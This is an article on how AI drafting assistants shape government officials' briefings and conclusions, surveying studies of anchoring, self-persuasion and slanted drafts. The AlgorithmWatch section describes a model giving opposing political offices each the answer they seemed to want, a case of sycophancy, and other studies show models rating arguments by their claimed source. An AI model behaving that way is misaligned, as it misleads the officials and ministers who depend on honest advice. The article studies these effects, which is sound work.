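# How AI drafting assistants change the judgment of officials who rely on them

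## What do officials use AI drafting assistants for?

An AI drafting assistant uses a large language model to summarise, structure or write text for an official. Civil servants use these tools to condense long reports, sort replies to public consultations, search archives, suggest policy options, and write first versions of letters, parliamentary answers and briefings. A briefing is a short document that gives a decision-maker the facts, the options and often a recommendation. An AI draft is text that the tool produces and an official then reads, edits or passes on.

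Some governments have built their own assistants. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, described two of them. Redbox summarises policy documents and had more than 1,000 users in two departments at the time, and Consult groups consultation responses. Singapore's officials have Pair Chat for writing and research, and a separate tool for generating ideas. Much of the public case for these tools is that they save time. They may also change what officials conclude, which errors they catch, which options they consider and which skills they keep, depending on the stage of the work at which officials use them.

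### How a language model produces a draft

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function, that its developers have trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. When an official attaches three reports and asks for a 400-word summary, for example, the software splits the request and the reports into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the draft is complete. Developers also train the model on ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to follow instructions and produce text that raters prefer.

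Redbox adds a search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the documents the official has uploaded and gives the model the passages that seem relevant, along with the instruction. This ties the draft more closely to the official's own sources, although the draft may omit passages that the search misses. Newer assistants work as agents, which search, write and revise in several steps before the official sees anything.

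AI drafting assistants can write false statements as fluently as correct ones, and as the Institute for Government pointed out, it can take knowledge of the field to notice the errors. The model also fills gaps in the instructions. If an official asks for "the main options" without saying how many or how to choose them, the model will still produce a tidy list.

### One briefing, from the evidence to the minister

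Suppose a subsidy for rural bus routes runs out in March and a transport minister has to decide whether to renew it. In Britain, a junior official in the buses team would have to write the advice as a "submission". *Making decisions in government*, the Institute for Government's guide for ministers, lists the usual contents: the reason a decision is needed, several options with their risks and benefits, a recommendation, and supporting evidence in an annex.

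The drafter starts with too much to read: an evaluation of the scheme, passenger figures, several hundred consultation replies and old submissions. Before writing anything, the drafter has to judge which evidence to use. Giving all of it to a model still requires judgment, because there are several ways to do so. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) ran 63 United Nations texts through four modes of use and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. Someone still had to weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight, and that choice shaped the resulting evidence.

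The drafter next chooses a framing, and can present the bus decision as a spending commitment that is about to lapse or as a service that villages are about to lose. Both descriptions are accurate. The drafter then sets out the options, which are to renew the subsidy, renew it at a lower rate, let it end, or give the money to local councils. Leaving one out is a decision that the minister may never know about. The recommendation builds on the framing and the options, and depends on how much weight the drafter gives to cost, fairness or rural voters. The Institute for Government warned that if a model writes the first version, it may put some political principles above others without this being stated, and an official who does not look for this can send a minister advice that runs against the minister's own views.

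The submission now enters the clearance chain, the series of officials who review a briefing before it reaches the decision-maker. Andrew Greenway, a former civil servant, called this a "sign-off gauntlet" in *Submissions of authority* (2017). He listed the possible reviewers as the press office, finance, the permanent secretary (the department's top official), scientists, statisticians, economists and the minister's special advisers. Greenway had seen submissions circulate for months. In the Australian state of Victoria, an official typically writes the brief and a senior executive approves it and presents it to the minister, according to the Victorian Public Sector Commission's *How to brief your minister*.

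Review is also a matter of judgment, and reviewers have little time for it. One former special adviser quoted in the Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser* could receive 30 to 50 submissions a day. The guide advises special advisers not to attempt expertise on everything, but to anticipate the minister's questions, flag omissions and widen the range of options. This is reasonable advice for someone with a few minutes per document, but it assumes that somebody earlier in the chain has checked the facts.

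An argument may be summarised several times before it reaches the minister in the red box, the case that carries ministerial papers. David Davis, the Brexit secretary from 2016 to 2018, complained in the Institute for Government guide of five- or ten-page documents that arrived under a two-page summary, a one-page summary and a private secretary's handwritten note. A language model can now write any of those layers. Since Redbox can summarise the recommendations in a submission, the bus paper could pass through a model twice, once when the junior official drafts it and again when someone more senior wants a short version.

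Researchers have names for what may go wrong along the way:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
- Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or position on a later judgment, as when a drafter who has seen the model's cost estimate never moves far from it.
- Homogenisation is the growing similarity of different people's work when they use the same tool.
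- Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work.

### The Regulatory Policy Committee's drafts

The Regulatory Policy Committee, a British public body, publishes opinions on the quality of impact assessments, the documents in which departments set out the expected costs and benefits of new regulation. In a blog post, the committee (2025) reported several months of experiments with AI tools. Its staff use them for minutes and for searching hundreds of past opinions for passages on similar issues. They have also written a "master prompt", a long, standing instruction that makes the model produce an opinion in the committee's style.

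The tool produced "acceptable first drafts" of routine documents, but the staff could not get a reliable verdict from it on the assessments they were reviewing. A prompt that was too critical produced objections to everything, while one that was too lenient missed real gaps in the analysis. The useful range between them was narrow and shifted with the quality of the assessment. The tool could check whether a department had followed the Treasury's Green Book, the official manual for appraising policy, but in the committee's view it could not judge whether the assumptions behind a cost-benefit calculation were defensible in context.

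The tool can affect expert judgment, which the committee says stays with people, even when it does work the committee considers mechanical. A search through past opinions, for example, determines which precedents the drafter sees, so it is part of choosing the evidence. Similarly, if the severity of a draft depends on the wording of a prompt, whoever edits that draft starts from a position that nobody on the committee has reached by reasoning. An experienced member may correct it at once, but the post reports no test of whether members do, and no count of errors in drafts with and without the tool. The committee added "at least for now!" to its claim that human judgment was still needed, and its list of things the tool cannot do may already be out of date, because the post dates from December 2025 and models have improved a good deal since.

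The committee was also considering two further uses of AI. The first was to train a model on its archive, which it said might make the drafts more rigorous or merely reproduce the house style more convincingly. The second was a service that would give departments AI feedback on an impact assessment before they formally submit it. Departments might then learn to satisfy the tool, or treat its comments as a forecast of the committee's verdict. With this service, a model could help to write the assessment, comment on it and draft the committee's opinion on it.

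### How common the practice is

No published figure gives the share of ministerial briefings that began as AI drafts. The available numbers measure things nearby.

The survey most relevant to judgment is from the United States, where the research and advisory firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Six in ten used AI at least daily, and 40% used it to write and edit statements, memos and reports. Axios did not explain how Penta chose its respondents, and the overall figure for daily use depends on the party mix, since 69% of Republicans reported daily use, against 57% of Democrats. Respondents who said AI informs their perspective could have meant anything from looking up a definition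 to adopting its conclusion.

The British figure has a far larger base. The 2025 Civil Service People Survey drew 343,961 responses from 102 organisations, and Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reported that 27% of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week. That the two percentages match is a coincidence. The British question was about time, so it counts an official who saves an hour on meeting notes and leaves out one who drafts every submission with AI but saves only forty minutes. The spread between organisations says more. At the science and technology department 57% reported the saving, and at the Treasury at least half did, compared with 22% at the tax authority and 6.5% at the Scottish courts service. Reported savings run high in some of the departments where policy writing is a large part of the work. (The 20,000 civil servants in the trial behind the UK government's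 *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* also reported time saved.)

The *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, looked for signs of AI use in the documents themselves. In December 2026 it used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, to check 260 policy documents that the UK government had published over four months. According to the Russian news site Infox.ru (2026), which quoted the analysis, the newspaper found that 7% of the material was AI-generated or AI-assisted. One Ministry of Defence document scored 85%, and some from the foreign and environment ministries scored above 70%.

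Pangram cuts a document into sections, classifies each one and reports the fraction it flags, so 85% means that the software flagged most of the text, not that there is an 85% chance a machine wrote the document. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, used the same detector on 3,068 American and Chinese government documents, in a study that Pangram partly funded. They took 2021, before the public had chatbots, as a baseline and found almost nothing flagged in any of their ten sources. By early 2026 the average flagged fraction was 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, with wide margins of error, and four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The near-zero baseline is good evidence that the rise is real. But paraphrasing can defeat detectors, unfamiliar kinds of text can confuse them, and present methods do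 not separate drafting from editing or summarising. Atkinson and O'Bryan therefore advised against confident claims about individual documents, which would include the *Telegraph*'s 85%.

AI-text detectors can't reliably show whether an official relied on a model's judgment, because they assess only the wording. An official who reaches a conclusion alone and asks the tool to polish the prose may score high, while one who takes the whole analysis from a model and retypes it in their own words may score close to zero. Outsiders can also run detectors only on what governments publish, which leaves out most advice to ministers.

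Departments may not have the figures either. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that a freedom of information request showed the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to check AI-generated information.

Irish departments told the *Irish Examiner* that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to the media or to TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). The rule remains in place although the number of parliamentary questions had risen to over 41,000 by early June, from 29,000 in the same period of 2025 (Burne, 2026, *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked*). In Britain, the Foreign Office and other departments have drafted parliamentary answers with Microsoft's Copilot,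 according to *UK civil servants use AI for parliamentary responses*, News Minimalist's digest of a *Daily Mail* report. The digest says the government defended the practice on the grounds that officials review every answer and ministers approve it. Although the Irish rule requires officials to write the answers themselves, a model can still affect which facts they have in mind if the permitted tools include one that summarises files.

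### What to compare an AI draft with

Ministers have always relied on other people's drafts, and those drafts steer their decisions. AI drafting assistants should be compared with that practice rather than with an official who reads everything and thinks alone. George Eustice and Greenway both criticised submissions written by people. Eustice, a former environment secretary, advised special advisers never to accept one with "three options, two of which don't make any sense at all" and a third that officials want. Greenway thought submissions often looked like a fait accompli and often failed to make clear what assumptions officials had made in reaching a recommendation.

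A fair test compares three conditions: officials who work with no draft, those who start from a colleague's draft, and those who start from an AI draft. In the bus subsidy example again, with invented numbers, suppose that 40 of 100 officials who see only the evidence favour renewal. With a colleague's draft that recommends renewal, 60 of 100 do, and with an AI draft that makes the same recommendation, 63 do. The AI draft therefore raises support by 23 percentage points compared with no draft, but by only three compared with a colleague's draft. Citing the 23 points as proof that AI sways officials would be misleading, because nearly all of the effect comes from having a draft at all. The two drafts also have to make the same case at similar length, since otherwise the experiment measures the difference between two arguments.

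The Institute for Government took the view that checking a model's work is similar to checking another official's. This is partly right, because people also make mistakes and have biases. But a reviewer can ask a colleague why an option is missing and get the actual reason, whereas an official who has passed on an AI draft may have to work out a reason afterwards. Reviewers also learn over the years which colleagues' figures need extra checking. And colleagues tend to make different mistakes, while a fault in a tool that every department uses can appear in all of their papers at once. Experiments are needed to show how much these differences matter.

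The right comparison for an AI draft also depends on who is reading it. For a junior official who would otherwise have started from an empty document, the comparison is with a blank page. The deputy director who clears the briefing would have received a draft anyway, so the comparison is with a draft that a colleague wrote without the assistant. Officials write some briefings only because the assistant makes them easy to produce, and for those the comparison is with no draft at all.

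The draft may be right in any of these cases, so a change of mind is not a harm in itself. Over-reliance means following the tool where it is wrong and the official's own judgment would have been right. Under-reliance means rejecting the tool where it is right and the official is wrong. In the bus example, the 23 officials' move towards renewal was harmful only if renewal was the worse choice.

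## Can an AI-drafted briefing be slanted when its facts are right?

A draft can push an official towards the worse choice even if every statement in it is true. In the bus example, suppose the evaluation of the scheme has four findings (again invented): two-thirds of passengers have no car, most routes serve villages with no other public transport, the cost per journey has risen by 40% in three years, and a third of the buses carry fewer than five people. A draft that mentions only the first two findings makes renewal look like the obvious choice, while one that mentions only the last two makes it look like a waste of money. An official who checks every sentence against the evaluation will find no errors in either draft.

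Selection of this kind is the simplest way to slant a draft. A draft can include all four findings and still lean one way through emphasis, if it opens with the cost and discusses the villages only in an annex. It can also express more confidence than the evidence allows. The wording of the prompt affects selection, emphasis and confidence, since an official who asks for "the case for renewal" will get a different document from one who asks whether to renew.

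There is no perfectly neutral briefing to compare a draft with, so researchers tend to keep the evidence the same and change something that should not affect the conclusion, such as the reader's name or the company that made the model. If the two drafts then differ on what the evidence supports, at least one is slanted.

### Selection and emphasis

Much of the selection happens before anyone writes a sentence. When Turobov and Coyle sent their 63 United Nations texts to a model one at a time, with fixed instructions, it returned 473 labelled passages under 57 overlapping themes. The researchers then wrote rules for merging the themes and ended up with nine. Working through the same texts with a customised chatbot, they built 12 themes from 713 labels. Both methods covered the same core areas, such as human rights and security, but a theme that is merged into another will not get its own line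 in a briefing. The human experts also caught unstated assumptions in the texts that the models missed. The chatbot used a 2024 model, and a newer one would probably miss fewer, but someone would still have to write the merging rules.

Emphasis can depend on how a source presents its evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how much each of four sources influenced the answers of six reasoning models that had to combine them. A source that made a bare claim had an equal share of the influence (25%) or less. When the same source came with valid methods and statistics, it dominated, and in marketing and public health its share reached 77–92%, leaving 8–23% for the other three combined. Some of this is sound judgment, because a good analyst would also give more weight to a source that explains its methods. But in a consultation on bus routes, a trade association that can pay for a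 survey might outweigh a dozen village councils that wrote letters.

### AlgorithmWatch's two tests

AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, tried the sort of prompts it expected officials to write. It published the results in April 2026, and *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reproduces two of the exchanges.

In one test, a supposed policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament asked a model for replies to two emails about AI regulation. The office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, supported strong rules and worried that without them the largest companies would entrench their power. The office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, worried that sweeping rules would favour companies that could afford compliance departments. Both offices said they wanted to be evidence-based and acknowledge uncertainty,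 and asked what "the evidence most strongly supports". The model wrote to Esken's office that strong regulation was better supported and to Merz's office that caution about sweeping regulation was, with medium confidence each time.

Either reply might be defensible alone, but they cannot both be right about which position has the better evidence. An official who saw only one would have had no reason to be suspicious, and asking for an evidence-based answer did not prevent the reversal.

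The test does not isolate the effect of the politician's name, because the two emails also expressed opposite worries and the prompt told the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". The worries alone may have changed the model's output. This would be an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to what the user seems to want. The distinction may not matter much to a department, because a drafter who names the minister will often mention the minister's views too. AlgorithmWatch described its tests as small-scale and the reversal as "not a universal pattern". Similar changes sometimes had no effect, and sometimes the chatbot detected that it was being prompted to support a particular view.

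In the other test, the model rated, from 0 to 1, an argument that climate policy should include nuclear power. It gave the argument 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to KOF, an economics institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that such a stance from the foundation was "highly implausible". That may justify doubting who wrote the argument, but it doesn't make the argument weaker.

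Michele Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch piece, gave more detail in a separate paper, *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). The model was Claude Sonnet 4, and it rated the argument 0.72 when the prompt named no source. All seven ratings came from one conversation, so the earlier ones may have influenced the later ones. Loi ran 26 such evaluations on two models, and in eight of them the ratings did not change at all. In October 2026 he withdrew his original effect sizes because the ratings were not independent.

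Loi then ran a larger study, publishing the plan in advance and collecting each rating in a separate request. The study collected 2,976 ratings from five chat systems and one specialised evaluator. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument at 0.36 when the prompt credited it to CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and at 0.64 when the prompt credited it to the College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument at 0.74 when credited to CODEPINK and 0.72 when credited to the College Republicans. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both ratings, so the effect depends on the combination of source and argument. GPT-4o showed little of this effect. The GPT-6 Sol result is much better evidence than the original pair of scores, and it comes from a newer model.

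Nationality has similar effects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found that four AI systems agreed less with statements when they were attributed to a person from China. In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to zero.

Loi argues that a model should not always ignore who is making an argument. The source matters when nobody can check a claim directly, and an argument against the speaker's own interests may deserve extra weight. In one of his early runs, the score for an argument for loosening Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the prompt attributed it to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. But Claude Sonnet 4 lowered the score of an argument attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation because it was similarly unexpected from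 that source. An official who asks for the strongest consultation replies can't tell whether the model will reward or penalize such an argument, and a reply that it ranks low may be left out of the briefing.

AlgorithmWatch had to guess what officials type, because governments seldom publish their prompts. *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle had asked ChatGPT as British technology secretary, but the government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". The tests therefore show that these reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in a ministry.

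### The choice of vendor

Departments that buy different models may get different readings of the same policy. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a since-revoked Biden administration rule on which countries could access the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described the rule as a national security document. When the researchers gave each model a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude picked out the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, but Grok still treated it as primarily an export control and missed the safety and oversight provisions. A briefing based on Grok's reading could be accurate in every line and still omit the audit requirement.

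The example comes from *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which tested six models on 91 policies. Four were American (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1) and two were Chinese (Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2). Each model scored every policy from 0 to 100 on 31 checklist items, grouped into five dimensions such as national security, antitrust and civil rights. Grok put more than 70% of its weight on a single dimension per bill, and more than 80% over a third of the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several goals in a policy. DeepSeek and Kimi, like Grok, often gave zero to dimensions they treated as irrelevant.

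It is harder to say which model was right. Carvão and colleagues compared the models with their own measure, which scores how close a policy's language is to each checklist item. It can detect that a bill discusses audits, but not whether the bill requires them or exempts companies from them. It also spreads its scores across different purposes. For 20 policies that the team had chosen as exemplars of AI safety, it gave an average of 53.3 for safety and 54.7 for national security. Any model that picks out one main purpose will look narrow by comparison, even if the bill really has only one.

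The team argued that the pattern was not an accident of the prompt, because it also appeared in 883 further documents. That many documents make random variation unlikely, but they don't rule out the prompt as the cause, because every model received the same prompt structure. The team left tests of other prompts to future work. A department could conclude that two vendors' models may give different accounts of what a policy is for, and that a drafter who uses only one won't see the difference.

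### Confidence about causes

Suppose employment is higher in districts with subsidised buses. The buses may help people get to work, or councils in richer districts may find it easier to run them. Writing in the draft that the subsidy "supports employment" assumes the first explanation without evidence. The claim may be true, so an official who looks only for false statements is likely to leave it in.

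In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether models warn that a correlation may not be causal. The test used six scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. Some prompts asked for academic scrutiny of the data, and others for practical advice. An answer counted as cautious only if it said that the evidence was insufficient, named a specific problem (such as a third factor that might explain both trends), and proposed further checks. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) answered 480 prompts in total. Depending on the model, 91.7–100% of answers to the academic prompts were cautious, compared with 6.7–18.3% of answers to the practical ones. Among the 200 practical prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one received a cautious answer.

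The models could write the caveats. When Okumura asked them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", caution returned in 71.4–100% of cases. This matters for briefings because asking for practical advice made the warnings disappear, and people drafting briefings almost always ask for practical advice.

The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, so the exact rates may not carry over to public policy. Three elements are also a lot to expect of a short recommendation, and Okumura did not report how often human advisers would have included them. Still, the gap between the two kinds of request is so large that a milder standard would probably not remove it.

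### Policies with surprising effects

Some policies do the opposite of what most people expect. When daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, because they treated the fine as a price. A model that relies on common sense would predict the effect of such a policy wrongly, and most readers would find its answer plausible.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had already measured. The test used five styles of prompt and 8,000 trials in all. When asked whether a policy had raised, lowered or not significantly changed an outcome, the models were right 69% of the time on the counter-intuitive cases and 68.2% on the obvious ones. These figures do not clearly support the paper's claim that models struggle to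 reason against intuition. The models did much worse on two cases, with 39% accuracy on the daycare fines and 38% on laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The research used in the test found that these laws raised violent crime, but economists still dispute this.

On the counter-intuitive cases of this type, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5%, while GPT-4.1 scored 43.2%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. This older weakness may be largely gone from the best models. Asking again seldom corrected a model's errors. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts raised accuracy on these cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so getting the same reply again doesn't confirm that it is right.

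The effect of the prompt's wording is more worrying for officials. When He's prompt mentioned a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect, overall accuracy fell to 57.1%, from 80.8% with a plain question. Drafters put their departments' views in prompts, and a line such as "our analysts don't think the subsidy affects employment" could have the same effect. Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician also lowered accuracy, to 68.6%, whereas a template that made it list causes and possible confounding factors before answering raised it to 96.1%.

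### Have better models made better briefings?

*The End of the Policy Analyst?*, by Safaei and Longo, is the most direct test of machine-written briefings, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared briefing notes written by a language model, notes written by people, and notes drafted by the model and edited by people. Two panels of retired senior public servants graded them, and only one panel knew that a machine was involved. The model's unedited notes were not useful as policy briefings, though the graders' comments suggested that such notes could supplement an analyst's work. Safaei and Longo expected quality to improve significantly in the following years.

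Current models write fluent, well-organised documents, and the old grades no longer show the limit of what they can do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, now tests models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 82%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

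The remaining faults in the research tasks are the kind that slant a briefing. Hong reported that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A summary with no factual errors can still mislead a minister about what a study found if it gives a minor result as much space as the main one. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a bad sign for using a model to review drafts that a model helped to write, as could happen in the feedback service the Regulatory Policy Committee was considering. However, Epoch's tasks are not ministerial briefings, and nobody appears to have repeated Safaei and Longo's experiment with a 2026 model and serving officials.

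These tests measured what models wrote or how they scored an argument. The only human readers were the retired public servants, who graded notes but did not act on them, so the tests don't show how officials would respond to a slanted briefing. Merz's office might have taken the model's answer as proof that it had been right, or it might have recognised that the answer repeated its own worry and discarded it. An official who knows the bus routes would probably notice that the villages were missing, but the deputy director who clears the paper between two meetings might not.

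## Does an AI draft change the conclusion its reader reaches?

In most experiments on this question, people who worked with a slanted AI text ended up closer to its position, and few noticed. Two large trials found almost no change. The participants in these studies were students, members of the public, data analysts and scientists, and none of the studies recruited officials who advise ministers.

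Suppose an AI draft puts the yearly cost of a bus subsidy at £4 million and gives mostly arguments for renewing it. A deputy director who only reads the draft may then estimate a cost close to that figure, an effect called anchoring. A junior official who has spent a morning tidying the arguments for renewal may have come to believe them. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, and it requires the official to take part in the writing.

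### Anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In front of each participant, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. The participant first said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

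In a second test, students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people do the first few steps, adjust upwards from there and stop too soon. Other psychologists, among them Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, later argued that the comparison itself causes part of the effect, because people who consider whether an anchor could be right think of reasons why it could.

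Both explanations fit the deputy director. Asking whether £4 million sounds right brings to mind rising fuel prices and a shortage of drivers. The deputy director also adjusts the figure only until it seems plausible, perhaps to £3.6 million, when the passenger data alone would have suggested £2.5 million. A figure in a draft should influence a reader more than a number from a wheel, because the draft gives reasons for it. Moving towards a figure from a tool that is usually right is often sensible, so a high weight of advice (how far a person moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance from their initial estimate) does not show that anyone has made a mistake.

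Experience may protect professionals from the influence of a suggested answer less than they expect. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

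A chatbot can also weaken an anchor. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that began inside the UK government, tested this on 3,793 British and American adults for *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Each participant saw either 100 or 50,000, and knew the number was random. They said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below it, then estimated the number of births. Some had no chatbot, some could click for one, and some saw its advice by default. A fourth group had a "reflective" version instructed to ask questions and not to give answers.

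Without a chatbot, the higher anchor raised the median estimate by about 24,000. Among people who saw the chatbot's advice by default, it raised the estimate by only about 2,000. The version that people had to click for also reduced the anchor's effect, but by less. The reflective version reduced it slightly, but BIT could not distinguish that reduction from chance.

People with no chatbot who had seen the anchor of 100 gave a median estimate of 589. The chatbot's advice raised that by about 8,200, bringing it close to the true figure of roughly 9,900. This may be less encouraging for AI drafting assistants than it looks, because the participants seem to have exchanged a bad anchor for a good one and would probably have followed a wrong answer as readily. That would also explain why the reflective version had so little effect, since it supplied no number to replace the random one.

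BIT's other tasks support this interpretation, because the chatbot's effect depended on the quality of its advice. The advice was sound on a question about sunk costs, which are money already spent that should not affect a decision. The sunk cost raised the share of people who stuck with an inferior meeting room by 16 percentage points among those who saw the advice, compared with 29 points among those without a chatbot. The advice was incoherent on a question about magazine subscriptions. Half of the participants saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as print and online together. The chatbot could identify the decoy as a sales trick and then recommend the expensive bundle because it compared well with the decoy. The decoy's effect on the share choosing the cheap subscription was about 20 points larger among people who saw this advice than among those without a chatbot.

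The subscription result is relevant to officials because submissions can contain decoys too. George Eustice complained about submissions that offered two senseless options and the one officials wanted. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, and a current model might handle the decoy better.

Uneven dropout is a serious weakness in BIT's figures. In the group without a chatbot, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who saw the advice by default and 65% of those with the reflective version. The people who left differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that, on worst-case assumptions about the missing people, some of the effects could shrink a great deal or even reverse.

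### Coming to believe what one has helped to write

Research on self-persuasion with language models began with an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people online to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue one side. The writers then answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people rated the opinions in the posts. The assistant shifted both the posts and the survey answers. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people were twice as likely to write in agreement with the assistant, and most did not notice its bias.

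The assistant's sentences in that experiment contained arguments. Arguments can change people's minds in any format, so writing might have had nothing to do with the result.

Several members of the same team tested this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, Science Advances, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

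In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. A control group wrote without help. Another group wrote with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Suggestions of about 24 words appeared as this group typed, and participants could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

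On a five-point scale, people who had used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. The gap is as large as if almost half of them had each moved one point. The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the fixed list, so the arguments alone cannot explain the whole shift.

The second experiment measured change within each person. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and some weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. People who wrote with the suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the views the suggestions favored, while the control group did not move.

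Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers had expected a warning to help, but "nothing helped," one of them, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American. Participants who were told about the bias, either before the task or straight afterwards, had their views shifted no less than those who got no warning. An on-screen notice telling officials that AI output may be biased would therefore be a weak safeguard, at least against this effect.

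### Why writing might change a view

Williams-Ceci described three possible explanations to Dolan, but said the experiments could not establish which was right. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their words and views differ, which leads them to adjust their views. The second is self-perception, in which people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have written. The third is biased scanning, in which writing for one side leaves that side's arguments fresh in memory, so they come to mind first when someone asks for an opinion.

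*Reactive Writers* (2026) examined people writing with an opinionated assistant that made suggestions within the text. It reports that these writers shifted from recalling their own ideas to judging and elaborating on the assistant's. An official who would have begun by remembering last year's complaints from the villages may instead begin by deciding whether the suggested paragraph is acceptable, and may never recall the complaints.

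In the essay on standardised testing, about 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes also shifted, which self-persuasion does not easily explain. Seeing the suggestions may therefore be enough, which would make the effect closer to anchoring. However, people can reject a suggestion's wording and type the same idea in their own words, so self-persuasion could still explain the shift. Participants also chose whether to accept suggestions, so comparing those who accepted none with the others is less reliable than comparing the randomly assigned groups.

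Which of these explanations is correct matters for officials because they often argue for positions that are not their own. A civil servant who drafts the case for renewal because the minister asked for it has little reason to feel dissonance, and can easily attribute the words to the request. Under the first two explanations, officials should therefore be harder to influence than people writing a personal essay. Biased scanning would affect both groups equally, because the arguments become easy to recall whoever asked for them. No study appears to have compared officials with personal essay writers.

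### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Participants in the autocomplete experiments gave personal opinions on public controversies. Policy analysts mostly make smaller, more technical choices, such as which measure of success to use or which theme a consultation reply belongs under.

Some earlier studies looked at how people sort text. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had experts find topics in policy interviews and assign them to passages, with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions sped up the work but also anchored the experts, which risked making their analysis less deep. The model's topic lists overlapped heavily with lists written by people but missed some topics specific to one document. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave online annotators suggested labels for passages on which reasonable people disagree.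 The annotators worked no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. In a consultation, that would change the number of replies counted as hostile.

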